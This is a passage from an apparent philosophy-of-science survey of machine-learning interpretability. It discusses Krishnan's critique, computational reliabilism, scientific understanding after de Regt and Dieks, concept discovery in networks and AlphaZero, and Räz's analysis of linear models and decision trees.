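Krishnan also warns that an account of what caused an output may not justify it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked for reasons, describes how their neurons are firing. The comparison fits a list of activations in a deep network, but not the pond tree. The tree reaches "no frogs" because the pond dries out in summer and lies above 1,500 metres, and an ecologist can weigh those facts as reasons.

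Interpretability could be only a means to other ends even if the notion were perfectly clear. Krishnan's conclusion therefore depends mostly on what those ends are and whether people can reach them some other way.

### Five ends

Lipton lists five goals that people hope interpretability will serve: trust in a model, causal inference about the world, transfer to new situations, information for decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions.

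Krishnan's argument is strongest when the goal is trust. Lipton himself observes that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, evidence of its accuracy is enough. The ecologist can get this evidence from the 400 ponds held back from training, without looking inside the model.

Causal inference also has a more direct method. To find out whether fish keep frogs away, the ecologist could add fish to 20 ponds chosen at random, leave 20 similar ponds alone and compare the two groups. The result would not depend on how the model works. But the ecologist might think of this experiment only after learning that the model relies on fish.

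Transfer is harder to test, because testing a model in new circumstances requires labelled cases from them. A physical model could supply those cases for the climate network that broke down beyond 4 kelvin of warming. Testing a network trained on observations of the real atmosphere would require observations from that warmer future, which do not exist yet. Knowing what the network relies on may then be the best available guide to whether it will keep working.

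The demand for information is difficult even to state without referring to interpretability. A doctor who asks to see similar tumours is asking for a post-hoc interpretation, and on Murdoch and colleagues' definition, getting information of this kind from a model is the same thing as interpreting it.

People can often detect unfairness with simple counts. Suppose a network detects 92% of melanomas on light skin but only 74% on dark skin. A hospital can discover this from patients' records and respond by collecting more photographs of dark skin, without understanding how the network works. But the hospital must first think to compare skin colours. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) note in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a system may have biases its makers never considered.

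Their explanation of when people need interpretability suggests a limit to Krishnan's argument. They hold that the need arises when people cannot state the problem completely, because they then cannot test a system for everything they want from it. Sorting letters by postal code does not require interpretability, because everyone knows what counts as success. Uncertainty alone doesn't create the need either. The estimated position of a missile may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is.

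Scientists are often in this position, especially when searching for an effect nobody has described yet. Krishnan could correctly reply that looking inside a network may not reveal the effect either, but this unreliability doesn't mean that scientists can do without interpretability.

### An end in itself, or something like money

Krishnan argues that interpretability serves other ends and concludes that we should stop talking about it. Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is too quick. They reply, among other things, that interpretability may also be valuable in itself, because it is closely tied to understanding, which many people consider an ultimate goal of science.

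They acknowledge a weakness in this reply. Scientists want to understand only the phenomena they find worth studying. A dermatologist wants to understand melanoma and may have no interest in the 40th layer of a network that detects it. In that case, the goal is to understand melanoma, and understanding the network matters only if it is necessary for that goal. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists need intelligible means of understanding, while Emily Sullivan denies that scientists must understand a model well to learn from it.

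Some researchers, however, study the network itself. Computer scientists still do not know why deep networks generalise as well as they do, and those who study that question want to understand networks for the same reason a dermatologist wants to understand melanoma.

Beisbart and Räz also suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. People can describe everything they buy without mentioning money, but they still have good reason to earn it, partly because they don't know in advance what they will need. Similarly, an engineer who understands a model can repair it, notice an unexpected bias or judge whether it will work in another country, without having planned for any of these.

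The comparison assumes that understanding really does help with many different tasks. One task that Krishnan mentions is combining human judgement with a model's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss a demanding standard for success at this, on which a person and an AI system working together must make fewer errors than either would alone:

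L(team) < min(L(person), L(AI))

Here L is the average error on the same cases. If a radiologist misreads 12% of scans and a network misreads 8%, the two together must misread fewer than 8% to meet this standard. Ferrario and colleagues report a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which teams on average did not meet it, and on prediction tasks did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Showing people explanations did not reliably help.

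This counts only partly against the comparison with money. The studies tested whether on-screen explanations improved decisions, and people can read an explanation without understanding the model. The findings show that current explanations are often a poor means of improving decisions, but they are weaker evidence about what a radiologist who understood the network could do.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, shows what following Krishnan's advice could look like. Grote treats opacity in medical machine learning as a problem only so far as it threatens two purposes: making sure that models generalise, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Any method that serves these purposes is a candidate solution, even if it leaves the model opaque. Krishnan acknowledges making no "decisive case" for abandoning the word "interpretability".

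### Belief without transparency

Philosophers have developed their most detailed alternative to interpretability as a means of justification. It builds on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A child who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing that a dog is there, even though the child knows nothing about retinas. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning under the name computational reliabilism.

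On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. An algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Durán adds that the algorithm must have a propensity to give good results across the range of cases it is meant for, not just a good record so far.

Durán contrasts this with justification through transparency, which requires people to trace how an algorithm's internal workings lead to its output. For example, researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Someone who favours transparency would show how the system linked the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Durán would instead cite evidence that the system is reliable, which he sorts into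 three groups of indicators.

* **Technical performance** covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data, tests against independent observations and the past successes of similar methods. BenevolentAI uses a search method with a good record on problems of this kind. Failures count as well. The software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing.
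* **Scientific practice** covers how well the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of its field.
* **Social construction of reliability** covers the debates, replications and tests through which scientists and others come to accept or reject an algorithm.

Durán uses the microscope as a model for how these work together. People rely on it because its makers used the laws of optics, because trained observers know what to look for, and because other scientists can accept or reject what those observers report.

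Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough, using the example of a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from other people. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one random photograph from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. Durán misreads the score as 95% of photographs classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

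The network does well on technical performance, but that does not justify the belief that someone is a criminal. It fails on scientific practice because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in criminology connects it with the distance between a person's eyes.

Durán also argues that transparency could not have helped, because it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. This is unconvincing, because a person who checks a long division line by line also justifies the answer by the steps that produced it, and that is not circular. Transparency might even have exposed the mistake. If a heat map had shown that the network was responding to shirt collars, people could have rejected the network without a theory of criminality. Durán concedes in a note that a defender of post-hoc explanations could make a similar argument.

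### What a good record leaves open

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) separates three aims of computational reliabilists: getting around opacity, justifying beliefs about the reliability of computational processes, and reassuring people that they can trust computational methods. Achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others. For example, a hospital might have good evidence that a network is accurate but still be unable to tell a doctor when to overrule it.

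Alvarado's favourite comparison for algorithms is with pigeons, which people can quickly train to find cancerous masses on X-rays. In the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, Alvarado argues that neither the birds' success nor an algorithm's is a reason to get rid of radiologists, and that people overrate algorithms because algorithms do mathematics. This is a persuasive argument against replacing radiologists, since their work includes much more than detecting masses. It gives a doctor less reason to doubt what a well-tested pigeon or algorithm finds on a particular X-ray.

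Durán could answer that a pigeon has a track record but no connection to the science of cancer. But deep networks have a similar problem, because their opacity hides whether they rely on anything a specialist would recognise. It may therefore be hard to check any deep network against the indicator Wu and Zhang's network failed without some interpretability.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that test results alone cannot justify belief in a network's reliability. One reason is underspecification, where training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the ecologist also recorded water temperature. In one mountain range, high ponds are cold, so a model that relies on altitude and another that relies on temperature could each be right about 380 of the 400 test ponds. But the two models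 would make opposite predictions about whether frogs live in a cold pond at sea level in the far north.

The other reason is that rare cases may be missing from the test. If one pond in 1,000 is of some unusual kind, there is about a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) that the 400 test ponds include none of them. Duede points out that in many fields extreme events are much more common than they would be under a bell curve, so a network may be used on many kinds of case that its makers never tested.

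Computational reliabilists can accept all this, because they never relied on test results alone. Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks. But he denies that the justification is the same as for instruments or human experts, because scientists have a different relation to the processes behind a network's outputs. If Duede is right, Durán's comparison with the microscope is weaker, since scientists have no counterpart to the laws of optics for predicting when a network will fail.

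Another difficulty is saying whose belief is justified. If two hospitals use the same reliable network, but one has thorough validation records and the other has none, the definition gives doctors in both the same justification, because the network is equally reliable in both. But only the doctors with the records have a reason they could give a patient. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that if computational reliabilism is to guide action, people need this internal kind of justification, which depends on what each of them has access to. They expect this to require institutions that divide the work of checking. It does not require transparency, because the doctor needs access to evidence about the network, not to its weights.

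Durán admits that he has no general method for weighing the indicators or resolving conflicts between them, and that reliability can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local clinicians' judgement. Computational reliabilism is a good example for Krishnan of an end that people can pursue without interpretability, though they may still need some interpretability for new circumstances and deep networks.

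### Models that only make suggestions

Much of this difficulty disappears when scientists do not have to trust the model. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they test it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream of a snake biting its own tail. Nobody had to show that the dream was reliable, because chemists could test the structure.

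Duede applies the distinction to deep learning. If scientists can verify a network's output independently, the network's opacity is irrelevant to whether they should accept the output. Doctors can test baricitinib, for example, by comparing patients who receive the drug with patients who do not, and the result of the trial will be equally good evidence whether the idea came from a transparent program, an opaque one or a guess. Opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the output itself as a claim about the world, because then only the process that produced it could justify the claim.

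Opacity can still make discovery slower and more expensive, because tests take time and money. A program that suggests 10,000 drugs, 20 of which work, is of little use to a laboratory that can test 50. Chemists who knew why the program suggested each drug might choose better candidates. But the gain here is in efficiency, and a good record of past suggestions would help too. Scientists also cannot always test a model's output independently, for example when a network forecasts the climate of 2100.

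### Correct proofs that their authors do not understand

In mathematics, the desire for justification can be separated from the desire for understanding. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Once it accepts a proof, the only remaining question about correctness is whether the formal statement matches what people meant. If mathematicians wanted only justified belief, such a proof would satisfy them even if nobody could follow it.

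In 2026, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had to decide what it wanted from papers besides solutions to open problems. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. For the 2027 conference, the organisers limited each author to five submissions and required a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

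Some of the reasons for these rules are practical. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665. The limit of five papers is meant to control this volume and has no bearing on the value of understanding. The organisers also feared a flood of mediocre papers and talks by people who could not answer basic questions.

The video rule is better evidence. A paper with a flawless proof can fail because its authors cannot explain it, so the organisers must want something besides correct results. They describe the conference as a place for researchers to learn about new developments, which requires more than a list of true theorems. Krishnan could still treat understanding as a means, since understanding a proof helps researchers choose the next problem. The rules do not show whether computer scientists would still want to understand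 proofs if AI chose the problems as well.

A proof also differs from a trained model in that people can read its steps, and those steps establish its conclusion. A network's weights establish nothing about melanoma without evidence from patients. The organisers ask authors to understand the theorem and the ideas behind its proof, not the language model that may have found them. The case therefore supports Beisbart and Räz's suggestion that researchers want to understand a subject as well as hold justified beliefs about it, but not the further claim that they must understand the model that helped them understand the subject.

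## What scientists mean by an intelligible theory or model

In 2005, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without working it out in full. This test differs from the one used by STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, whose organisers ask authors to show that they understand a proof by explaining it on video. De Regt and Dieks had physics in mind, but researchers have since applied their test to neural networks.

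### Seeing consequences without calculating them

Hempel thought that understanding was only a psychological by-product of explanation, and so of no interest to philosophers of science. De Regt argues instead that science aims at correct explanations, that scientists need theories they can use to construct them, and that science therefore needs intelligible theories. A reviewer of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that an empiricist could reject the first premise, because explanations might be valuable only as a means of getting the observations right.

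In De Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees well enough with observation and is internally consistent. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. He presents this as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so a theory that fails it could still be intelligible in some other way.

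De Regt and Dieks's main example is the kinetic theory of gases, in which a gas is a huge number of moving molecules and pressure is the effect of their hitting the walls. With this picture, someone can predict without calculation that heating or compressing a gas will raise its pressure. Heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container speeds up the molecules, so they hit the walls more often and harder, as the University of Calgary's *The Kinetic-Molecular Theory Explains the Behavior of Gases, Part I* explains. Pushing in a piston while keeping the temperature the same shortens the distance the molecules cover between hits, so each square centimetre of wall receives more hits per second.

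The exact calculation takes longer. Eastern Illinois University's *Kinetic Theory of Gases* simplifies it by assuming a cube with sides of length L, in which a third of the N molecules move back and forth along each axis at speed v. A molecule of mass m that bounces off a wall changes its momentum by 2mv and returns after a time of 2L/v, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Multiplying by N/3 molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure P. With V for the volume, L³, the result is:

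PV = (1/3)Nmv²

The formula shows that doubling the molecules' speed makes the pressure four times as high. Someone who pictures the molecules hitting the walls can also see why, since they hit twice as often and twice as hard. A student who has only memorised the formula can calculate the new pressure but may have no idea what to expect before doing the calculation.

### Skills that change over time

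De Regt, in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, ties a theory's intelligibility to whether scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully, so a theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists but not to another. Simplicity, familiarity, causal stories and pictures can all make a theory easier to use, but which of them help depends on what the scientists have learned to do.

Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, states that two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Many of Newton's contemporaries, including the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, expected physics to explain motion by bodies pushing on one another, and found attraction across empty space absurd. Later generations of physicists, who had different training and expectations, learned the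 same law as students and reasoned with it easily. They could see at once that a planet twice as far from the Sun is pulled a quarter as strongly.

Huygens is also a problem for the criterion. He was one of the best mathematicians in Europe and could follow Newton's reasoning from the law to the orbits. If seeing a theory's consequences is enough to make it intelligible, Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens, whatever he thought of it. The most plausible answer is that the criterion measures whether scientists can use a theory, and Huygens was complaining that Newton's theory lacked a cause he could believe in.

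Quantum mechanics provides a cleaner comparison, because physicists had two versions of the same theory. In 1925, Werner Heisenberg developed matrix mechanics, which represents quantities such as position and momentum as infinite tables of numbers. Few physicists knew how to calculate with them. A year later, Erwin Schrödinger published wave mechanics, which uses the kind of equation physicists already knew from sound and light. Schrödinger soon argued that the two were mathematically equivalent, but many physicists found his version much easier to work with.

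For an electron in a narrow box, the wave version of quantum mechanics requires a whole number of half-waves to fit into the box, as on a guitar string. Shortening the box shortens the waves, and shorter waves mean more energy, so the electron's energy rises. In the matrix version, physicists calculate the same energies using infinite tables of numbers, which gives them much less to picture.

Schrödinger believed that physicists needed pictures to understand a theory. Lord Kelvin had earlier gone further and asked for a mechanical model. De Regt argues in *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* that pictures are useful but not required. He builds on Heisenberg's idea that physicists intuitively grasp a theory once they can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in simple cases. Physics students now learn matrices early, and many find them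 the natural way to think about an electron's spin, for which no good picture exists.

### What-if questions and skills

The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski propose another test. They hold that people understand a phenomenon to the degree that they can correctly answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different. One such question is what the pressure would have been in a container twice the size. By this test, understanding comes in degrees, and exact answers count as well as rough ones.

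The two tests can give different results for the linear model with 500 genes. A plant biologist can look up the weight of gene 17 and say exactly how the predicted yield would change if that gene were more active, but may have no sense of which kinds of plant the model generally predicts will have high yields. The biologist then understands a good deal about the model by the what-if test, but the model may not be intelligible to them by de Regt and Dieks's test.

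The what-if test also needs a rule about help from computers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat models and diagrams as extensions of a scientist's own thinking, which is reasonable, since few people can do much physics without paper. But if every answer from a computer were allowed, anyone with a fast network could answer thousands of what-if questions about its predictions by running it, and so would count as understanding it very well. The test is more informative if people must answer at least some of the questions before they run the network.

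Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* requires more than the ability to give right answers. Someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their purposes, and are responsible for having gained those skills. A radiologist's ability to spot tumours on an X-ray counts as a skill because the radiologist learned it through deliberate practice and can direct it. Good eyesight is also an ability, but a person with perfect vision does not understand more than someone with slightly weaker eyes.

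Stuart argues that pragmatic understanding underlies other kinds, because people can grasp an explanation only if they can use its concepts, which in science usually takes skill. He also concludes that present AI systems cannot have pragmatic understanding, because most philosophers of AI deny that these systems are responsible for what they do. His conclusion conflicts with the view of Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt, who proposed a benchmark in 2024 that would measure understanding in both people and machines by their performance, including the range of what-if questions they answer correctly.

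The condition of responsibility seems unnecessary for judging whether a model is interpretable. Suppose two engineers can predict a network's errors equally well, one after years of practice and the other through a natural gift. The first deserves more praise, but the network is just as intelligible to the second. Stuart allows for a kind of understanding that deserves no praise, such as recognising a stop sign. His distinction between skill and ability is more useful here, because a skill can carry over to new cases and people can teach it.

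### Feeling that one understands

The philosopher J. D. Trout objected in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. According to Beisbart and Räz, Trout attributes this to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning a result that one could have foreseen it. That year, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they tried to write out how the devices worked.

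De Regt and Dieks's criterion avoids this objection because it refers to an ability that other people can test, rather than to the feeling that a theory makes sense. An examiner can ask physicists what heating will do to a gas before anyone calculates or measures, and count the correct answers. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) based their work on this account partly because researchers can use it in experiments. The same method works for trained models, as when Van der Waa and colleagues asked people to predict a system's advice in new situations.

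Trout replied that de Regt had misread the objection, which was about telling genuine understanding from a counterfeit. He added that an account based on skills obscures what makes an explanation scientific. A test of ability does fail to make Trout's distinction, because people can make correct predictions with a false theory. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and they could use this idea to predict that a candle in a sealed jar would go out once the air had absorbed all the phlogiston it could hold. Stuart credits chemists of this kind with pragmatic understanding of combustion even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

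De Regt accepts this consequence in *Scientific understanding*, where he holds that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory be intelligible, not that it be true, and that scientists can therefore gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that this view is too permissive. An ecologist could say that the frog avoids high ponds because it dislikes wind. This explanation is consistent, easy to reason with and compatible with the survey, but it may be completely wrong. Passing an ability test is good evidence that someone can use a theory or model, but much weaker evidence that they know why something happens.

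### Whether interpretability depends on the audience

If intelligibility depends on skills, so does interpretability. Computer scientists have reason to dislike this, because they want to compare methods for making models interpretable and couldn't if the results depended on each user's taste. Lipton, for example, warned against designing methods merely to satisfy subjective demands.

Beisbart and Räz hold that it is a matter of fact whether a method has dealt with a given aspect of a model. They add that a definition of understanding can leave out the feeling of understanding if it refers to an ability, such as correctly inferring what would have happened if things had been different.

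Their point about aspects covers differences in what people want to know, but not quite differences in skill, where two people ask the same question about the same model and only one can find the answer. Dependence on skill doesn't make interpretability subjective either. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching, but anyone can check with a tape measure. Similarly, the claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete until someone adds to whom and for what, but researchers can then test it and may find it false. A developer who calls a model interpretable after showing it only to other developers has evidence only about whether developers can interpret it.

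### Networks that may use concepts people lack

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics and the products of every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. In 2022, they described AlphaFold as such an oracle because it predicted protein shapes without directly giving biologists new understanding. They also argue that if a computer found the best material yet for batteries, chemists would not understand it until they could use the principle behind it in other cases without a computer.

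A model can have an explicit formula for its predictions and still be unintelligible. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a trained network is fully transparent mathematically, because anyone with the weights can write down the expression it computes. But people generally cannot interpret that expression in terms of the thing it is about. The individual weights of a network that recognises melanoma, for example, do not stand for anything in the skin. In the gas formula, PV = (1/3)Nmv², every symbol stands for something in the gas, so physicists can think about molecules instead of symbols.

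De Regt later worked on this problem with Florian Boge, who distinguished two kinds of opacity in networks. Their paper *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* considers whether a network could make discoveries that physicists cannot understand.

1. Scientists understand phenomena by means of theories and models.
2. Theories and models consist of concepts.
3. Networks appear to form useful concepts that nobody gave them.
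4. Some of these may be concepts that people do not have.
5. A network could therefore discover something that physicists cannot yet understand.

One concept that networks seem to have found is invariant mass. Many particles decay too quickly to reach a detector, so physicists work out a particle's mass m from the energies E and momenta p of the particles it leaves behind. For two of them, in units where the speed of light is 1:

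m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

The concept lets physicists foresee that a new particle would produce a characteristic bump in a chart of the values of m, because many collisions would give nearly the same value. In 2012, physicists found such a bump for the Higgs boson among pairs of photons.

Boge and de Regt report that some networks trained on basic data such as momenta and angles did no better when they were also given quantities like invariant mass, which suggests the networks had already extracted that information. They add that when Chang and colleagues erased the information about mass that their network relied on, the charts of the other quantities barely changed. Physicists who lacked the concept of invariant mass might not have noticed that anything was missing.

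Iten and colleagues (2020) forced a network to pass all its information through a layer of only a few units. When they trained it to predict the swings of a simulated pendulum, those units came to represent the two constants in the pendulum's equation, one for the restoring force and one for friction. When they trained it on the positions of the Sun and planets as seen from Earth, the units came to represent angles in a Sun-centred system.

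These examples support the third step, but in all of them the researchers recognised a concept they already knew. Krenn and colleagues doubt that such rediscoveries show much about new science, because people who know the answer may unintentionally build it into the design or the choice of data.

The evidence for the fourth step comes mostly from images. In one example, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with more confidence than it had given "panda". Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later trained a network on images in which only fragile patterns of this kind distinguished the classes, and it still did well on ordinary test images. The patterns are therefore real regularities in the data, although people do not see them.

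A regularity that people cannot see is still not necessarily a concept. Boge thinks it is enough to say that networks imitate the acquisition of concepts, and he thinks this makes the problem worse. The argument may not need networks to actually acquire concepts, because either way physicists would have a network that predicts well using something they can neither name nor reason with. Boge and de Regt also doubt that networks will reliably find new phenomena in particle physics without substantial help from theory. Such help would give physicists more to reason with from the start.

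### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a network relies on a concept people lack, people might still be able to learn it. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts that human players did not have.

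AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues chose positions on which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They recorded the activity of one layer of the network at each step t, written z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for a worse one, and searched for a list of numbers v, most of them zero, such that:

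v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step

Each v is a candidate concept, something the preferred line has more of. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero tries to avoid. They also checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in one late layer the resulting inequalities held for 99% of new test cases for concepts about which pieces are on the board, but only 76% for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish.

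Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more on the tests than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

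The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter is less typical of human games, as the network represents them, but some human player may still have had the idea.

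Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

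| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small for their counts. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The improvement is probably not luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

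The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the training may only have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. Each player also studied different concepts, so the result for any one concept comes from a single person. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and a sample of four players is too small to support a much stronger claim.

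In a puzzle for one concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board to attack, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster, who described a related idea as "not natural", solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

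If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they could foresee some of AlphaZero's choices without its search, which is close to what de Regt and Dieks ask for. They would have come to understand chess rather than the network, since they never saw the network's activity or the list v. They may also have gained a skill without an explanation. Schut and colleagues admit it is not clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and they offer their descriptions only as approximations. The teaching was also unusually easy to arrange in chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human and its moves could serve as the answer key, whereas physicists searching for an unknown particle have no answer key.

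## Why some simple models are easy to grasp

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles learned to foresee only some of its moves, but people can foresee every prediction of some models. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines four kinds of model that statisticians have long considered interpretable and asks what makes them so. Most philosophers have instead started with deep networks and asked what keeps them from being interpretable.

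### Functional interpretability

Räz defines functional interpretability as the degree to which people understand a model's predictor function. The definition applies to trained models and covers the whole function, not single predictions. A model's inner workings matter only if they help people understand the function. The definition also doesn't consider whether the function describes the world accurately, so a model can have high functional interpretability and still predict badly.

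Räz starts here because supervised learning is mainly for making predictions, and because people cannot ask why a model behaves as it does until they know roughly what it does. Understanding the whole function also answers many smaller questions. Räz argues elsewhere that someone who understands it no longer needs separate explanations of which changes to an input would have changed a prediction, because the function already implies them.

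Räz borrows two tests from the philosophy of science to explain what grasping a function involves. The first, proposed by de Regt and Dieks, is whether people can predict a model's behaviour qualitatively. The second is whether they can say what would happen if an input changed. An invented example shows how the four kinds of model do on these tests. A botanist wants to predict how many centimetres a plant will grow in a season from the average temperature T, in degrees Celsius, and the rainfall R, in millimetres.

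### Linear models

The general form of a linear model, such as the one for wheat yield, is:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

The computer chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared errors on the training data as small as possible, usually with an exact formula. Suppose the botanist's model is:

f(T, R) = 2 + 0.5T + 0.01R

At 12 degrees and 500 mm, the model predicts 2 + 6 + 5 = 13 cm. Two more degrees add 1 cm, and would do the same at 300 mm or starting from 25 degrees.

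Räz finds several properties that make a linear function easy to grasp. Its graph is flat, and people can picture it when there are one or two inputs. Each weight has a plain meaning, and the contributions of the inputs add up. A given change in an input also has the same effect everywhere, which is true only of linear functions.

Because of this last property, the botanist could work out the whole function from three predictions. With both inputs at zero the model returns 2, with only T raised to 10 it returns 7, and with only R raised to 100 it returns 3. But this works only if the botanist already knows that the model is linear, since countless other functions would give the same three predictions. This need to know the function's form supports a point Räz adds to the two borrowed tests, that people grasp a function partly through its notation.

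Lipton doubted that linear models deserve their reputation for being interpretable when they have many inputs, as the model with 500 genes does. Räz accepts this but replies that every kind of model becomes harder to grasp as inputs are added, so the problem is not specific to linear models. It is still a reason to treat interpretability as a matter of degree, since a reader can look up any one of the 500 weights without having an overall picture of the function. A method called the lasso can recover some of that picture. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the biologist might have to consider only 12 genes.

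Lipton also warns that a model's weights depend on which variables the modeller includes. Räz considers this a real problem for understanding the world with the model, but not for understanding the model itself. In the flu example, the models with and without age are equally easy to grasp, even though the one without age could easily mislead a reader about vaccines.

### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and predicts one value in each. The botanist's tree has three:

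* 5 cm if R is at most 400
* 9 cm if R is above 400 and T is at most 15
* 14 cm if R is above 400 and T is above 15

In general, if the regions are A₁ to Aₘ and the predictions are c₁ to cₘ, the function is:

f(x) = c₁I(x ∈ A₁) + c₂I(x ∈ A₂) + … + cₘI(x ∈ Aₘ)

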